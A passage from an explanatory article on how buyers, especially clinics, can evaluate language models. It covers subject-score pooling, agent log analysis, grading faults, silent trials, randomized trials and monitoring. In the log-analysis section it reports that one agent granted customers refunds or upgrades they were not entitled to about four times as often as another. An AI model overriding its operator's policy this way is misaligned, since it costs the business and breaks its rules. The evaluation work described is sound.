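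They prove that the typical error of separate estimates shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions in the subject. The error of full pooling shrinks with the much larger total number of questions, but it includes a bias as large as the biggest difference between ability in a subject and general ability. Their compromise does about as well as whichever of the two is better. In simulations with 100 models and 18 subjects of 50 to 100 questions each, the compromise was more accurate for individual subjects than separate estimates at every level of difference they tried.

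On MMLU, the estimated ranking of models for clinical knowledge was practically identical to the general ranking. The rank correlation with the general ranking was 0.993 for professional law but only 0.442 for college mathematics. When Xie and colleagues forced all the subjects to share one ranking, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, mostly because the method stopped counting questions on which those models had done well.

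The first of these results doesn't justify skipping a hospital's own clinical test. The penalty pulls each subject's ranking toward the general one and can make the two identical, so a correlation of 1 is partly a product of the method. Raw subject scores, which the penalty doesn't affect, had a median correlation of 0.92 with each other. The models ranged from one billion to 238 billion parameters, and about 98% were community-made variants, often of the same few originals. Frontier models from rival companies probably have less in common.

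Whether borrowing results from other fields helps a buyer depends on how similar the fields are. Suppose model B leads by 6 points on the hospital's 50 triage cases, with a standard error of 5.5, and model A leads by an average of 4 points on a large set of other medical tests. If gaps in triage typically differ from that average by 3 points, the combined estimate has A ahead by 1.7. If they typically differ by 10, B is ahead by 3.7. The hospital's choice would depend on this typical difference, which it has little data to estimate, so it should test more triage cases.

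Borrowing from other tasks is most dangerous when a task is unlike the rest, because the method treats most of an unusual result on a short test as noise. Such a task may be the one that most needed a specialized test.

### Testing the whole system

The buyer should test the model with the prompts, search tools, length limits and software it will use in practice. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two trials that show how much this setup matters when doctors use GPT-4. In the first, doctors with GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with their usual resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. The second used the same cases and scoring, but the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their views. Doctors scored 82% to 85% this way, compared with 75% for those using their usual resources.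 Changing how the doctors and the AI worked together seems to have raised scores more than many model upgrades would, although the comparison is between separate trials.

Buyers evaluating agents should read the logs, which record each step the system took, as well as count successes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the case for this in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service job with 50 tasks, and found that half the tasks had faults, such as a reference answer that broke the airline's own policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

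Those two figures imply that agents passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. Some increase was inevitable because Kirgis and colleagues first looked at tasks that almost every agent failed. But they then checked the tasks by hand, and a task with a wrong reference answer shouldn't count against any agent. Faults of this kind lower every score and shrink the gaps between models, so they affect size and adequacy claims more than order claims.

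Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo completed similar shares of the tasks, but the logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when simulated customers pushed for refunds or upgrades they weren't entitled to. The ratio is imprecise because it comes from just 13 tasks, but an airline would want to know about the difference before choosing a model.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps for this kind of analysis:

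- Decide what it is for, such as finding cheating or finding dangerous actions.
- Make sure the logs contain everything the agent saw and did.
- Write a rubric for labeling behavior, and check the labels against human judgments on logs that nobody used to write it.
- Measure how often each behavior occurs in successes and in failures, without assuming that it caused either.

Using one AI model to read another's logs raises the question of whether the reading model is itself reliable. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behavior in a finished log is much easier than doing the task, and that reading existing logs is cheaper than running more tests. Their answer seems right for behavior that a rubric can describe clearly, like an unauthorized refund, but it is less convincing for subtle professional errors, where the human check matters most.

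### Errors in the grading

Faulty grading can distort scores more than a small sample does. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) traced one such fault in τ-bench. The grading function works out the correct final state of the customer database by resetting the database and running the reference solution, then leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, but Chen's software graded each session again after it had ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself. When Chen replayed 4,320 sessions against a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent came first.

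A buyer can catch many such faults in an afternoon. Chen recommends checking that a system that does nothing fails, that the reference solution and an acceptable alternative wording both pass, and that grading the same session twice gives the same result and changes nothing. The full set of eight checks caught 54 of 57 faults that Chen deliberately introduced, but the method could not be applied to a second benchmark whose software was built differently.

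Human graders make mistakes too, and even random mistakes increase the number of cases a buyer needs. Suppose two models truly differ by 5 points, 15% of cases are discordant, and graders misjudge 5% of answers at random. The measured difference shrinks to 4.5 points, and the share of cases that appear discordant rises to about 22%. The buyer then needs about 840 cases instead of 470, so having two people grade each disputed answer may be cheaper. Biased mistakes are worse because adding cases doesn't reduce the bias. Graders should therefore not know which model wrote an answer, and a buyer who uses an AI grader should check it against experts separately for each model.

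### Running silently beside current practice

In a silent trial, or shadow deployment, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody caring for the patients sees its output, so they get their usual care. Researchers later compare the system's answers with what happened. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses of language models when a full randomized trial isn't feasible.

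*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trial of a program that predates the current generation of models. The program used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On held-out images from its original dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a random patient who needs surgery than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On new patients, the AUROC was 0.50, and the program flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

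The new patients were younger, and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. After Kwong and colleagues saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 on a further group of patients. No benchmark would have revealed this problem, because it was in the hospital's own files.

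A clinic could run both of its finalists silently and compare them on the same live cases. At 100 chest-pain messages a day, it would have 470 cases within a week, though it would take about 50 days to see 100 heart attacks. The clinic would also learn how often the software crashes and how long it takes to reply.

But nobody responds to a silent system's advice, so a silent trial can't show what people would do with it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can't directly establish whether AI reduces pathologists' workload and reporting time. A silent triage model also can't ask the patient questions, so the trial can't show whether one model is better at drawing out symptoms. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found no clear guidelines for silent trials and great variation in how hospitals run them (*Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*,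 2026).

### A trial with users

Raman and colleagues propose a staged evaluation that leaves expensive experiments until last. Evaluators first choose a benchmark and compare its card with the intended use. They then collect a sample of real conversations, check how much performance falls on them, and fix any large drops before continuing. Next, they rank their assumptions about what people will do with the answers and look for existing evidence on each. They run behavioral studies or randomized trials only for important assumptions that nobody has tested. Sometimes they can change the system so that an assumption holds, for example by sending patients a reminder to follow urgent advice.

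Checking the conversations would take more than the "only a few samples" they cite in arguing that this is affordable. An evaluator would need about 100 questions from each group to detect the 12-point drop they found when patients instead of doctors wrote the questions, and more than 400 to detect a 5-point drop from 95%. Their broader point still holds, because a clinic that finds a 30-point drop at this stage avoids the cost of a trial.

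For the trial itself, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 recommendations. Several deal with problems that are worse for AI than for drugs:

- People in the control group can open a chatbot on their phones, so researchers should record what everyone actually uses. The main analysis should still compare people by the group they were assigned to.
- Both groups should have the same interface apart from the AI, or a better screen layout could pass for a better model.
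- Graders should not know which group produced the work, and researchers should report how well the graders agree.
- Researchers should fix the model version and report it.
- They should measure people's skill and experience with AI before assigning them to groups, since both could change the effect.

The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for new claims, p < 0.005 instead of 0.05, and suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. That requires roughly 170 to 300 people in each group, about 70% more than the usual threshold requires. The stricter threshold makes sense for a published claim that other hospitals will rely on, but less so for a clinic choosing between two equally priced models, because the clinic gains nothing by waiting for evidence that strong.

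A trial is a poor way to choose between models that perform similarly. Suppose 44% of patients choose the right level of care with model A and 49% with model B. Even at the usual significance threshold, detecting the difference would take about 1,560 people in each group, because different people use each model, so their results can't be paired. A clinic should normally choose its model in the earlier steps and use the trial to find out whether that model improves on current practice.

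The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies. Following all 33 is also a lot of work for a small team, but a clinic can adopt just the easiest ones, such as fixing the main outcome in advance and hiding the groups from graders.

### Models replaced before the trial ends

A trial may take a year, and by then the developer may have released several new models and withdrawn the one being tested. The guidelines acknowledge that AI changes too fast for traditional experiments to keep up. Critics could reasonably question whether such a trial is worth running.

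One reply is that much of what a trial measures isn't specific to the model. If nurses ignore urgent warnings because the warnings appear at the bottom of the screen, they will probably ignore a new model's warnings too. Another is to let the model change during the trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* cites a proposal to treat updates as part of the trial, with continuous monitoring under the trial's governance. Such a trial measures the effect of a clinic's whole policy for using and updating AI, which may be what a hospital wants to know, but it can't show which version helped or harmed patients.

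The clinic's own test cases are the most practical safeguard, because the clinic can run a new version on them before switching. If the old and new versions are equally good overall, and one is right where the other is wrong on only 6% of cases, about 520 cases give an 80% chance of showing that the new version is less than 3 percentage points worse. The clinic should add recent cases from time to time and keep all its test cases out of developers' training data. If the new version behaves very differently, for example by asking patients many more questions, the clinic should repeat the silent run and perhaps the trial.

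### Monitoring

There is little evidence on how best to monitor a system after adoption. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in health care, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for retiring models, but few studies of how organizations put these into practice.

Counting severe errors is a slow way to detect an increase in them. If they double from 1% of cases to 2%, a clinic would have to check about 1,000 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing. It can notice some causes much sooner by tracking what tends to change first, such as the model version, the share of complex messages, and how often staff overrule the system.

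The clinic needs to review a regular sample of the messages the system marks as routine and follow up on what happened to those patients. Staff will quickly discover a false alarm when they call the patient and find nothing wrong, but they may never hear about a heart attack that the system marked as routine, since the patient might go to a hospital elsewhere. If the clinic reviews only flagged messages, a model that misses more heart attacks will appear to be improving because it will raise fewer false alarms.
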